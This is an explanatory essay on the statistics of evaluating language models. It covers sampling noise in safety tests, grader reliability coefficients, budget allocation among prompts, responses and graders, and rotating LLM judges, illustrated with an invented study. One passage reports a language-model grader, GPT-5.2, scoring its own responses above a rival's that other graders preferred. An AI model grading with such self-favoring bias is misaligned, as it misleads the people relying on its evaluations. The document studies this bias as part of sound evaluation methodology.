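If a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of its responses to each prompt, and those responses score 1 while all others score 4, its long-run average is 3.7. In 35% of studies with ten prompts and one response per prompt, every response would score 4. The average would then be 4.0 with a standard error of zero, and readers would see no sign of the dangerous advice.

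Ten harmless responses are weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that fails a quarter of the time would still give ten harmless responses in about 6% of studies. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of responses, a study needs about 300 responses. A failure that rare still matters for a popular product, because 100,000 uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a few responses per prompt with many. Four models first answered 90 prompts about risky topics three times each at temperature 0, and all scored well, from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. When the models answered the same prompts up to 100 times, every model failed at least once on more prompts than before. Broadwater reports that models with similar scores in the short test could have quite different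 failure rates in the long one.

Part of this was to be expected, because a model has more chances to fail in a hundred responses than in three, so the number of prompts without any failure was very unlikely to rise. The two tests also used different scoring rules. Three responses to each of 90 prompts make 270 responses, which is enough to estimate a model's overall failure rate fairly well unless failures are very rare. The longer test mainly adds the failure rate on each prompt, which can distinguish a model that always fails on one prompt in ten from a model that fails a tenth of the time on every prompt.

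The models also failed in different ways. In 9,000 responses at temperature 0, Gemma 3N complied with about 14% of the requests it should have refused, while GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish about 6% of the time. An average score would combine these failures into one number, even though a user can spot gibberish at once but may not recognize harmful advice.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't prevent failures. GPT-OSS-20B failed more often at temperature 0 (about 8% of the time) than at 0.8 (about 3%). The four models are small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the chance of missing a failure is calculated the same way for any model.

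### Whether newer models vary less

Using one response per prompt would become less of a problem over time if newer models gave more consistent responses. There is some reason to expect this on questions with right answers. If a model has probability *x* of answering a question correctly, the variance of a single result is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.5 and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Wang found that more accurate models have more questions that they almost always get right or almost always get wrong. In Wang's fitted formula, a model with 90% accuracy has about a third of the response noise of a model with 50% accuracy.

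Part of that improvement comes from the test becoming too easy. On a harder test, the same model again gets many questions right only some of the time.

Scores near the bottom of a scale also vary little from run to run. In Gautam and colleagues' comparison with 36 scenarios, the smallest models had the lowest standard deviations across runs, at 1.1 and 1.5 points, and the largest had the highest, at 4.9 and 5.0. The smallest models scored below 5 out of 100, so their scores had little room to vary.

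More capable versions of one model don't show a clear pattern either. Shaik and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in six modes with increasing amounts of computation. Their confidence intervals, which depend on the spread between three sets of responses per mode, narrowed from ±3.07 points in the lightest mode to ±0.77 in the fourth. In the mode with the most computation, the interval was ±3.57, the widest of all. With so few sets, much of this could be chance.

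Sarkar compared larger and smaller models from the same developer. When GPT-OSS-120B analyzed the same prompt twice, the two lists of rules and conditions shared on average 39% of their combined items, compared with 77% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. For two Mistral models, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. These comparisons concern model size, not release date. The study also included two successive releases from MiniMax, but they shared only two prompts, and both releases were perfectly consistent on those. These results don't show whether the quality of the output varied, because two differently worded responses can earn the same score.

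Scores in the middle of the rubric have the most room to vary from one response to the next, and all six models in the invented study score there. An author comparing these models, which were released over time, therefore can't assume that the newest one's scores vary least.

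## Checking reliability by re-grading and re-sampling a subset

The invented study has sixty responses, each scored once, so there is no way to tell how much of the variation in scores is noise. Scoring about half of the responses again gives a rough estimate, and researchers can do this after a study is finished if they kept the responses. They rarely check individual graders this way. *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters* (Cohen, 2017) cites a review of 75 studies, only seven of which reported how consistent graders were with themselves.

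### Three checks on thirty responses

The author draws thirty responses at random, five from each model and three to each prompt, and uses them for three checks.

For the re-grading check, the original grader scores the thirty responses again in a new order, with new codes and without the old scores. Cohen points out that two readings by the same person aren't truly independent. A grader who remembers a response may also remember its score, so the grader should wait until the details have faded before rereading. A few weeks is a reasonable delay for a few dozen texts, but the grader's standards may change if the delay is much longer.

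In the second-grader check, someone else scores the same thirty responses with the same rubric, without seeing the first grader's scores. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) did this with 100 of the 320 responses that a first expert had labeled. On one coding question, agreement between the two experts (a kappa of 0.54, on a scale explained below) was about as low as agreement between the study's language-model grader and the first expert (0.52). Without the second expert, the low agreement would have looked like a fault of the language model.

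For the re-sampling check, the author sends the same thirty prompts to the same models and has the original grader score the new responses. It's best to shuffle these with the thirty old ones, so that any drift in the grader's scoring since the first round affects both sets equally. The original grader then has sixty texts to score, as many as in the first round, and the second grader has thirty.

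Readers can do some of these checks on someone else's study. If the responses are public, a reader can act as the second grader. If the prompts and model versions are public, a reader can collect new responses, unless the company has withdrawn or updated the model. Only the original grader can do the re-grading check.

| Check | What can change the score | Variance in the invented study | What the check misses |
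|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | Re-grade noise | 0.10 | The grader's severity and taste |
| Second grader | Grader-by-response effect, re-grade noise | 0.25, plus a constant gap between the graders | Errors that both graders make |
| Re-sampling | Response noise, grader-by-response effect, re-grade noise | 0.50 | Severity, and the choice of prompts |

To get these variances, the author takes the difference between the two scores in each pair, computes the variance of the differences and halves it, because each difference contains the noise of two scores. For example, if six of thirty re-graded scores change by one point, three up and three down, the variance of the differences is about 0.20, and half of that is 0.10. For the second grader, the author should first subtract each model's average difference, which reflects how the two graders differ in severity and in their leanings toward particular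 models.

Subtracting one check's variance from another's further separates the sources of variance. The second-grader variance minus the re-grading variance gives 0.15 for the grader-by-response effect, and the re-sampling variance minus the second-grader variance gives 0.25 for response noise. These estimates are rough; with thirty responses, the 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.15.

### The intraclass correlation

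Researchers usually report such checks as a coefficient, most often an intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences among the responses. For the responses of one model, let *D* be the variance of those differences, *G* the variance of the graders' constant shifts and *E* the variance of everything else. Two forms of the ICC treat the constant shifts differently:

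consistency = *D* / (*D* + *E*)

absolute agreement = *D* / (*D* + *G* + *E*)

When *k* graders all score every response and their scores are averaged, *G* and *E* are each divided by *k*. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, lists the usual labels. ICC(3,1) is the consistency of a single grader and ICC(2,1) is the absolute agreement. ICC(3,*k*) and ICC(2,*k*) are the same measures for the average of *k* graders.

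With two graders, a spreadsheet can calculate both consistency and absolute agreement. Consistency is twice the covariance of the two graders' scores divided by the sum of their variances. Absolute agreement is the same fraction with the squared difference between their average scores added to the denominator, apart from a small correction.

In the invented study, *D* is 0.85 (prompt, model-by-prompt and response), *G* is 0.20 (severity and grader-by-model) and *E* is 0.25 (grader-by-response and re-grade noise). The consistency of two graders is therefore 0.85/1.10, or 0.77, and their absolute agreement is 0.85/1.30, or 0.65.

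When the same grader scores everything twice, the grader-by-response effect of 0.15 is the same both times, so it counts toward the supposedly real differences instead of the error. The grader's severity drops out of the formula. The re-grade reliability is therefore (0.85 + 0.15)/1.10, or 0.91.

### Why the lone grader's number flatters the study

A lone grader can produce only the 0.91. This figure counts the grader's personal reactions to particular texts as part of the quality of those texts, so it doesn't mean, as many readers would assume, that only 9% of the variation in scores is error. If the grader likes an evasive answer in March and still likes it in April, the reliability goes up. The 0.91 would also be the same if the grader scored every response a full point too strictly.

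The number also applies only to these exact responses. If the grader scored new responses to the same prompts, the correlation with the old scores would be 0.60/1.10, or 0.55, because only the prompt and model-by-prompt effects would stay the same.

None of these coefficients measures how well the study distinguishes the models. Of the 0.85 in real differences, 0.40 comes from the difficulty of the prompts. If the two graders scored only one model's responses to one prompt, the only real differences would be the response component of 0.25. Their consistency would then fall from 0.77 to 0.50, even though they graded just as carefully.

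A reliability coefficient describes a grader together with a set of responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* criticizes a published rule under which a model is essentially unfit to grade if its reliability falls below 0.7, since the responses might just have been too similar.

The same problem affects the choice of a subset. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people rate 300 samples spread evenly across low, middle and high scores, and warns that this wider range raises the agreement figures. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) deliberately included many contested texts in a small sample, which had lower agreement than the full collection. Drawing the subset at random avoids both problems. An author who wants to re-check the strangest scores should do so separately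 and leave them out of the coefficient.

Re-grading is still worth doing because it can show that a grader can't reproduce their own scores, which would be a serious problem for the study whatever scores a second grader gave. Consistent scores would rule out only that problem.

### Averaging several scores

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability *r* of a single score:

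reliability of the average of *k* scores = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the same calculation as dividing the error by *k*. With two graders in the invented study, consistency rises from 0.77 to 0.87 and absolute agreement from 0.65 to 0.79. The formula also accounts for the rise from 0.75 to 0.94 that *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* reports with five gradings.

The formula assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. If the lone grader scores every response twice and averages the scores, the formula correctly predicts that re-grade reliability will rise from 0.91 to 0.95. But absolute agreement with other graders rises only from 0.65 to 0.68, because the grader's tastes and severity are the same in both readings.

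Another mistake is to report the reliability of an average that the study doesn't use. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.571 for one annotator's grade and 0.802 for the average of a panel, and correctly says that its analyses use the panel averages. In the invented study, two graders score the thirty responses in the subset, but the published averages use only one grader's scores. The relevant figure is therefore 0.65, the reliability of a single grader, although statistical software will also print 0.79, the reliability of the two graders' average.

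### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa (named after Jacob Cohen, not the author of the essay study) starts from how often two graders give exactly the same score. It then corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would match if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. On a 1 to 5 scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

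weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is the distance between the two scores with linear weights and the squared distance with quadratic weights. Quadratic weights therefore give a one-point gap a penalty of 1 and a three-point gap a penalty of 9.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure, but it computes the expected disagreement from all graders' scores pooled. It works with any number of graders, and they don't all have to score every response, so it is convenient when a second grader scores only part of the subset.

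For two graders on a 1 to 5 scale, these three coefficients measure roughly the same thing, so a paper that reports all three adds little to reporting one. Quadratic weighted kappa equals the spreadsheet formula for absolute agreement except for the small correction, and alpha with squared distances usually gives a similar value.

An agreement coefficient that gives partial credit for close scores can be high even when graders often give different scores. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar, three language models rated responses from 1 to 5 with an alpha of 0.82. They gave the same score 59% of the time, and 92% of their scores were within a point of each other.

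### When scores bunch or a grader is strict

Suppose two graders score twenty responses and both give eighteen of them a 4. Of the remaining two, the first grader gives one a 5 and the other a 4, and the second grader does the reverse. They agree on 90% of the responses, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. Weighted kappa is the same, and the ICC is also about zero.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but nearly every label was "correct" and kappa was 0.067. Some researchers use Gwet's AC1 in such cases, because its correction for chance depends less on how common each answer is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered yes to one yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time,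 and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846.

It makes sense to report both the low kappa and the raw agreement. The low kappa shows that the scores barely distinguish one response from another, which matters if the author wants to rank models. The raw agreement matters for claiming that nearly all responses were acceptable, because it shows that the graders seldom contradict each other.

A constant difference in severity between graders has the opposite effect on some coefficients. If the second grader scores every response exactly one point lower than the first, the correlation and the consistency ICC are both 1, although the graders never give the same score. With the score variance of 1.10 in the invented study, quadratic weighted kappa would be 0.69, which could still be mistaken for decent agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend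 computing both forms of the ICC, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure indicates a systematic difference between graders.

The gap between two graders' scores, in rubric points, is easier to understand than either coefficient. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026), two instructors scored 930 student responses from 0 to 15. Their consistency was 0.82, and one instructor's scores averaged 0.65 points lower than the other's. For 95% of the responses, the difference between the two scores should lie between about −3.9 and 2.6 points. Consistency was high mainly because the students' work varied so much, and a student's score could still differ by several points depending on who graded it.

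A claim such as "Model F averages 3.7" needs absolute agreement. Consistency is the relevant form of reliability for comparing models that the same grader scored.

### What twenty or thirty responses can show

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the three coefficients in the invented study, assuming that each estimate happens to equal its true value.

| Responses scored twice | Re-grade reliability (0.91) | Two-grader consistency (0.77) | Two-grader absolute agreement (0.65) |
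|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.90 | about 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.82 to 0.96 | 0.58 to 0.88 | about 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 60 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.65 to 0.86 | about 0.1 to 0.8 |

A consistency of 0.77 on thirty responses could come from graders who agree very well or from graders who are barely usable. The real intervals are somewhat wider than the calculated ones, which treat the responses as independent even though several answer the same prompt.

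The intervals for absolute agreement hardly shrink as the number of responses grows. Two graders provide only one comparison of severity, which is weak evidence of how much graders differ in general. Only more graders would narrow the intervals substantially. Thirty responses are enough to measure the gap in severity between these two graders, with a standard error of about 0.13 points.

Estimating a coefficient precisely takes many more ratings. In the sample-size calculation for *Accessible 2D video-based system for gait kinematic analysis*, a study of how people walk, estimating an ICC of 0.80 to within 0.08 required 71 participants, each rated by four examiners. The invented study has only sixty responses.

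The re-grading check can also produce a simpler number, the share of scores that change. If six of thirty change, the long-run share could be anywhere from 8% to 39%.

In a small subset, a few responses can determine the agreement coefficient. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The models' alpha was 2.1 times the examiners'. After removing three answers on a point that the regulations don't settle, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Recomputing the coefficient with each response left out in turn is a quick way to find such cases, which often reveal a gap in the rubric.

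### Estimating one grader's reliability from three graders

Cohen proposes a way to estimate a grader's own reliability without a second reading. It requires three graders, A, B and C, who have all scored the same texts. If they share the same idea of quality, only their individual noise lowers the correlations between them, and the correlation between A and B is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Three correlations then determine three reliabilities:

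reliability of A = (correlation of A and B × correlation of A and C) / correlation of B and C

Suppose graders A and B correlate at 0.72, and each correlates with grader C at 0.60. The formula gives A and B a reliability of 0.72 and C a reliability of 0.50. The more common method, averaging each grader's correlations with the others, gives 0.66 for A and B and 0.60 for C, which understates the reliability of the two better graders and overstates C's.

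The method doesn't help a lone grader, and it depends heavily on the assumption that graders share an idea of quality. In the invented study, all three correlations would be 0.77, so the formula would return 0.77 instead of the true re-grade reliability of 0.91. It would count the graders' stable differences in taste as noise. Cohen acknowledges that the estimate is too low when graders' underlying judgments differ. Dividing it by the true correlation between those judgments corrects it. Here that correlation is 0.85, and 0.77/0.85 is 0.91, but an author would need re-grading data to learn the correlation.

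The method also needs a lot of data. The simulations in Cohen's 2016 report on it used 500 ratings per grader. With thirty responses, the errors in the three correlations would combine to make the estimate very uncertain. If the original grader is still available, re-grading is simpler.

### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers and found that the papers rarely explained how they handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch's eleven-item checklist mostly covers yes-or-no verdicts, but much of it applies to a 1 to 5 rubric.

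The type of scale determines which coefficients make sense. For 1 to 5 scores, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa or another coefficient that takes the order of the scores into account. For yes-or-no criteria, they show that five popular statistics, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, are always equal, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence.

They also ask for the full table of verdicts, since a symmetric coefficient can't show which grader is stricter. For the invented study, the table would be a five-by-five grid of first scores against second scores.

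Researchers need to state how they handle responses that a grader couldn't score, since the choice can change kappa. In one worked example with 100 judgments, dropping the "cannot assess" verdicts gives a kappa of 0.42, counting them as failures gives 0.39, and treating them as a third category gives 0.37.

The level of aggregation matters more when a rubric has several traits. In Kim and colleagues' study, the instructors' consistency was 0.82 on the total score but −0.04 on "quality", one of the five traits, so a reliable total can include a trait score that is unreliable.

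For confidence intervals, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend resampling whole groups of related scores instead of single scores. In the invented study, the author would draw ten prompts at random with replacement, keep every re-scored response to each, recompute the coefficient, and repeat the process a few thousand times. With only ten prompts, the resulting interval is approximate.

The list of paired scores, with the prompt, model and grader for each, is the most useful thing to publish. For thirty responses it fits on a page, and anyone who prefers a different coefficient can calculate it from the list.

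## Dividing a fixed budget among prompts, responses and graders

An author who can pay for more grading has to choose between new prompts, more responses to existing prompts and more graders. Collecting only one response per prompt is often the best use of the money.

### The case for one response per prompt

Suppose the author can afford *B* responses from each model. Asking each prompt *K* times leaves enough for *B*/*K* prompts, and Miller's formula for the variance of a model's average becomes:

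(*K* × variance of *x* + average variance of *ε*) / *B*

This is smallest when *K* is 1, because a response to a new prompt helps average out both prompt noise and response noise, whereas another response to an old prompt averages out only response noise. In the invented study, the visible standard error for fifty responses from one model is 0.15 if each response is to a different prompt and 0.26 if there are five responses to each of ten prompts.

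*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated attempts add little precision on a coding test. Sixteen models attempted 99 recent programming problems five times each under two sets of instructions, and an automatic judge ran their code. On average, a model got the same result in all five attempts on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited attempts would therefore have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. With five attempts per problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models were still too close to tell apart.

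These percentages are probably low for open-ended work, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.3 and most problems were either clearly within a model's ability or clearly beyond it. In the invented study, unlimited repeats would narrow the visible interval for one model's average by 26%.

The same reasoning applies to how much of each response graders check. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a contest for systems that answer questions with citations. The organizers didn't have the budget for people to check every cited passage, so they had them check only the first citation in each sentence so that they could cover more topics.

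### When repeats are worth the money

The argument assumes that a new prompt costs no more than another response to an old one. Often it costs much more, because someone has to write the prompt, check it and describe what a good response contains. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of responses per prompt is then about:

√(average variance of *ε* × cost of a new prompt / (variance of *x* × cost of another round of responses))

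For a comparison of two models in the invented study, the variance of *ε* is 0.50 and the relevant part of the variance of *x* is the model-by-prompt component, 0.20. Grading one more response from each of the six models takes half an hour. If writing a prompt takes two hours, the formula gives √10, or about three responses per prompt. If it takes fifteen minutes, the formula gives about one. A second response is worthwhile if writing a prompt takes more than 24 minutes.

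On the coding test, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeated attempts become worthwhile once a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as one attempt. At that ratio, however, the formula gives exactly one attempt per problem. Because attempts come in whole numbers, a second is worthwhile only when a new problem costs about seven times as much as an attempt.

Sometimes there are no more prompts to add. If a licensing exam has forty questions, an author who has used all forty can only spend the rest of the budget on responses or graders. The author may also care only about certain prompts, such as the ten questions a clinic sends a model every day, and adding others would change what the score measures.

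Rare behavior is another exception, if the author wants to know what happens when people ask the same prompt repeatedly. One response per prompt can't distinguish a model that always fails on one prompt in ten from a model that fails a tenth of the time on every prompt. If someone picks a prompt at random and asks it ten times, the first model has a 10% chance of failing at least once, and the second has a 65% chance.

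A few responses per prompt are enough to estimate roughly how often a model would succeed at least once, or every time, in a longer series of attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) makes these predictions by using five attempts per task to estimate how the model's chance of success varies from task to task. For sixty attempts, the predictions were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points on 3,600 science questions and 4.8 points on sets of thirty mathematics problems. Using each task's observed success rate instead gave errors of about 13 points on both. But with only thirty problems, the predictions' 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, so ten prompts would reveal very little about rare failures.

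Zhou and colleagues think the main reason to repeat anything on their test is to estimate response noise, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. The pilot's estimates are rough, but they can show whether more repeats would help.

### Five times the grading in the invented study

Suppose the author wants to know the difference between two models' average scores and has a budget of 300 gradings instead of 60. The extra gradings could be used for new prompts, extra responses or extra graders.

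Prompt difficulty and the grader's severity cancel. The other five components remain, and each counts twice because both models have their own errors. With *p* prompts, *r* responses per prompt, *g* graders per response and one grading by each, the variance of the difference is:

2 × (model-by-prompt / *p* + response / *pr* + grader-by-model / *g* + (grader-by-response + re-grade noise) / *prg*)

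For the original study, this is 2 × (0.020 + 0.025 + 0.050 + 0.025), or 0.24, and the standard error is √0.24, or 0.49. The table shows each term for the original study and for five ways of using 300 gradings. The last column is the standard error, which is the square root of twice the sum of the terms.

| Design | Model-by-prompt | Response | Grader-by-model | Grader-by-response | Re-grade noise | Sum | Standard error |
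|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.49 |
| Same grader scores everything five times | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.112 | 0.47 |
| Five responses per prompt | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| Fifty prompts | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.36 |
| Five graders on the same responses | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.35 |
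| Fifty prompts, five graders in rotation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.22 |

Increasing the number of prompts from ten to fifty reduces the standard error about as much as increasing the number of graders from one to five, but the two changes reduce different sources of error. With one grader, even unlimited prompts would leave a standard error of √(2 × 0.050), or 0.32. With five graders and the original ten prompts, most of the remaining error comes from the prompts and responses.

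In the last design, each grader takes ten of the fifty prompts and scores all six models' responses to them. Each response is graded only once, but each model's average still includes five graders' leanings, so the component due to those leanings shrinks to a fifth. Each grader scores sixty responses, as many as the lone grader in the original study.

Rotation also helps an author who can't add any grading. If five graders each took two of the original ten prompts, the sum would be 0.080 and the standard error 0.40. This is as precise as one grader scoring five responses per prompt, with a fifth of the grading. The author would need to find four more people who know the subject, or use several language models.

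If we only want to measure performance on these ten prompts, the model-by-prompt term no longer counts as error. The original design then has a standard error of 0.45, and using five responses per prompt reduces it to 0.35.

### CyclicJudge

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation with language models as graders. Five models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions ten times. All five then graded every response from 1 to 10, so each model's responses received 4,000 scores.

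The analysis splits each score into the model's average, a prompt effect, a response effect, a grader offset and a residual. It treats each model separately, so the grader offset combines severity with any leaning toward or against that model. For *n* prompts, *m* responses per prompt and *K* graders from a panel of *T*, the variance of the model's average is:

prompt / *n* + response / *nm* + residual / *nmK* + (grader / *K*) × (*T* − *K*) / (*T* − 1)

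The last factor is 1 with a single grader and 0 when the whole panel grades, because Zhu and colleagues take the panel's average as the correct score. They estimated these components on MT-Bench:

| Component | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Response | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
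| Grader | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |

The zeros mean response noise was too small to detect. With one response per question and one grader, the grader offset accounts for more than 94% of the variance in every model's average, because the formula divides the other components by 80. The grader offset also dominated on MindEval, a test of mental health support with fifty simulated patients.

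That 94% applies to a model's absolute score. Much of the offset cancels when one grader compares two similar models. Gemini's average ranged from 8.02 to 9.88 depending on the grader, but its lead over Claude ranged only from −0.08 to 0.29. The gap between a strong model and a weak one varied much more across graders. Gemini's lead over Qwen was 2.72 points when Gemini graded and zero when Qwen did.

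A grader's preference for particular models can determine which model ranks first. Four of the five graders scored Gemini 0.11 to 0.19 points above GPT-5.2. The fifth grader, GPT-5.2, scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini.

**Comparing ways to use the panel.** With *B* gradings per prompt, the researcher can have all five graders score each response, pick a grader at random for each response, or rotate through the panel. Leaving out the prompt term, which is the same for all three, the variances are:

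- All graders on each response: (*T* × response + residual) / *nB*
- A random grader for each response: (response + grader + residual) / *nB*
- Rotation: (response + residual) / *nB*

Rotation is never worse than the other methods. It uses every grader equally, so their average offsets cancel, and it applies each grading to a new response. On MT-Bench, with five gradings per question, it had 27% to 40% less variance than random assignment.

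Rotation saves less when the claim covers other questions of the same kind. For Qwen, random assignment gives a variance of 0.0067 and rotation 0.0044, but the choice of questions adds 0.0191 to both, so rotation reduces the total by only 9%. Most of the benefit comes from using several graders rather than from rotating them.

Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's. In 5,000 trials with five gradings per question, it differed in 51% of trials with a single grader for everything, 33% with random graders, 27% with all five on each response and 20% with rotation. With a single grader, the rate stayed at about half even with fifty gradings per question. This is roughly the rate to expect, because two of the five graders preferred a different model even with all the data, and Qwen scored itself almost level with Gemini. On MindEval,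 the top model differed in 20% of single-grader trials and never with the other methods.

**Limits of the result.** The trials drew on the same responses that determined the panel's ranking, so the methods that use the whole panel were bound to approach that ranking as the number of gradings grew. The flip rates measure how well each method reproduces these five graders' ranking, not whether experts would agree with it. Each grader was also one of the contestants. Rotation cancels only a grader's average offset. If a grader is strict about mathematics and lenient about fiction, its effect depends on which prompts it gets, so the researcher should assign prompts at random.

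Five language models may also count as fewer than five independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The nine counted as about 2.2 independent graders, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 for a panel of ten. These figures are based on errors on single items, and graders' leanings toward particular models may be more or less correlated. If those leanings were as correlated as the nine graders' errors, five graders would count as about two, and the best design in the invented study would have a standard error of 0.28 instead of 0.22.

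Rotation also assumes that every grader costs the same, so it doesn't suit an author who has one expensive expert and a cheap language model. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein et al., 2025) derives rules for splitting a budget between cheap and expensive raters while keeping the estimate of the expensive raters' average score unbiased. The savings were largest where examples varied a lot in difficulty.

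### One rating or many per response

Evidence from human graders also favors spreading them out. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments from professional translators. Three translators rated every system's version of each document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. They called a ranking stable if every significant difference in one simulated study had the same direction in another.

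For the same number of ratings, rating each translation once gave consistently more stable results than rating each translation twice on half as many documents. This supports the rotation in the last row of the invented study's table. It doesn't support using a lone grader, because even the single-rated studies divided the documents among six or seven translators.

Stability also depended on how the researchers assigned translations to translators for scoring. For English to German, giving one translator all the systems' versions of a document roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without any grouping. Giving each translator the same number of translations from every system, but from different documents, usually helped less because it cancels out a translator's severity but not their reaction to a particular document.

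Equal workloads made rankings more stable for German but less stable for Chinese. Riley and colleagues still recommend them, along with clear guidelines and training. All the raters were experienced professionals, so a second rating might help more when graders are less consistent than they were.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations with 1,000 items, detecting a difference between two models required at least 25 ratings per item. For a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 per item often worked best.

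However, they tested simulated models that predict how people would rate each item, for example how toxic a comment is. The better model's ratings follow the same distribution as people's, while the worse model rates some items slightly too high and others slightly too low. These shifts average out to zero, so the two models have nearly the same average score. A researcher can detect the difference only by comparing the model's average rating for each item with people's average, which requires a precise average for every item.

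An author who compares models' average scores doesn't need that precision, but it would matter for checking whether a language-model grader gives each response the score that experts would. The best split also depends on the metric. Homan and colleagues conclude that counting the items on which each model comes closer to people's ratings favors more items and fewer ratings per item. Their tables support this less clearly, since the smallest successful budgets for that metric also often used 100 ratings per item.

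Their simulation also treats all ratings as independent, as if no rater scored two items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one dataset, the same people had rated all twenty social media comments in a batch. When the simulation kept each batch's raters together, a significant result needed two to five times as many ratings, depending on the metric. Across their datasets and metrics, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100.

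### Why studies name different largest sources of error

Researchers have variously blamed prompts, responses and graders for most of the error in model scores. These findings can all be right, because the largest source depends on what the researcher wants to estimate and what the study varies. The invented study's components give four different answers:

| What the author wants to know | Largest source of error | Share of the error variance |
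|---|---|---|
| The model's average, from one score | Prompt | 31% |
| The model's average, from ten prompts and one grader | Severity | 48% |
| The difference between two models, from the same design | Grader-by-model | 42% |
| The same difference, for these prompts and this grader only | Response | 50% |

A study can only attribute variation in scores to factors that it changes. Messing found that disagreement involving the judges was the largest source of variation in a safety test, while questions were the largest in a multiple-choice test, which has an answer key and no judge. Zhou and colleagues used an automatic judge, so only problems and responses could differ, and problems accounted for more of the variation. Shaik and colleagues kept the questions and the panel of graders fixed, so they could compare only the variation between responses to the same question and the variation from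 grading the same response again.

The best way to divide the budget also depends on whether the scores are used to compare models. Wang found more noise from responses than from prompts, but when comparing pairs of models on the same questions. Riley and colleagues compared systems that shared a rater on each document, so the rater's severity canceled out, and covering more documents helped more than adding a second rating.

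Adding prompts reduces every source of error except the grader, so the grader's share of the error grows. With the 80 MT-Bench questions that Zhu and colleagues used, that share was more than 94%. With the same variance components and only ten questions, it would have been 69% to 80%.

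## Comparing two models on a few prompts

The main evidence that newer models do better is that the newest model beat the oldest. In the invented study, Model F scored an average of 0.8 points per prompt higher than Model A. Both models answered the same ten prompts and had the same grader, so the difference between them is more precise than either model's average score.

### The paired standard error

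For each prompt, the author subtracts Model A's score from Model F's. The ten differences average 0.8. To get their variance, the author adds up their squared distances from 0.8 and divides by nine, one less than the number of prompts, because the average itself comes from the same data. Then:

paired standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of prompts)

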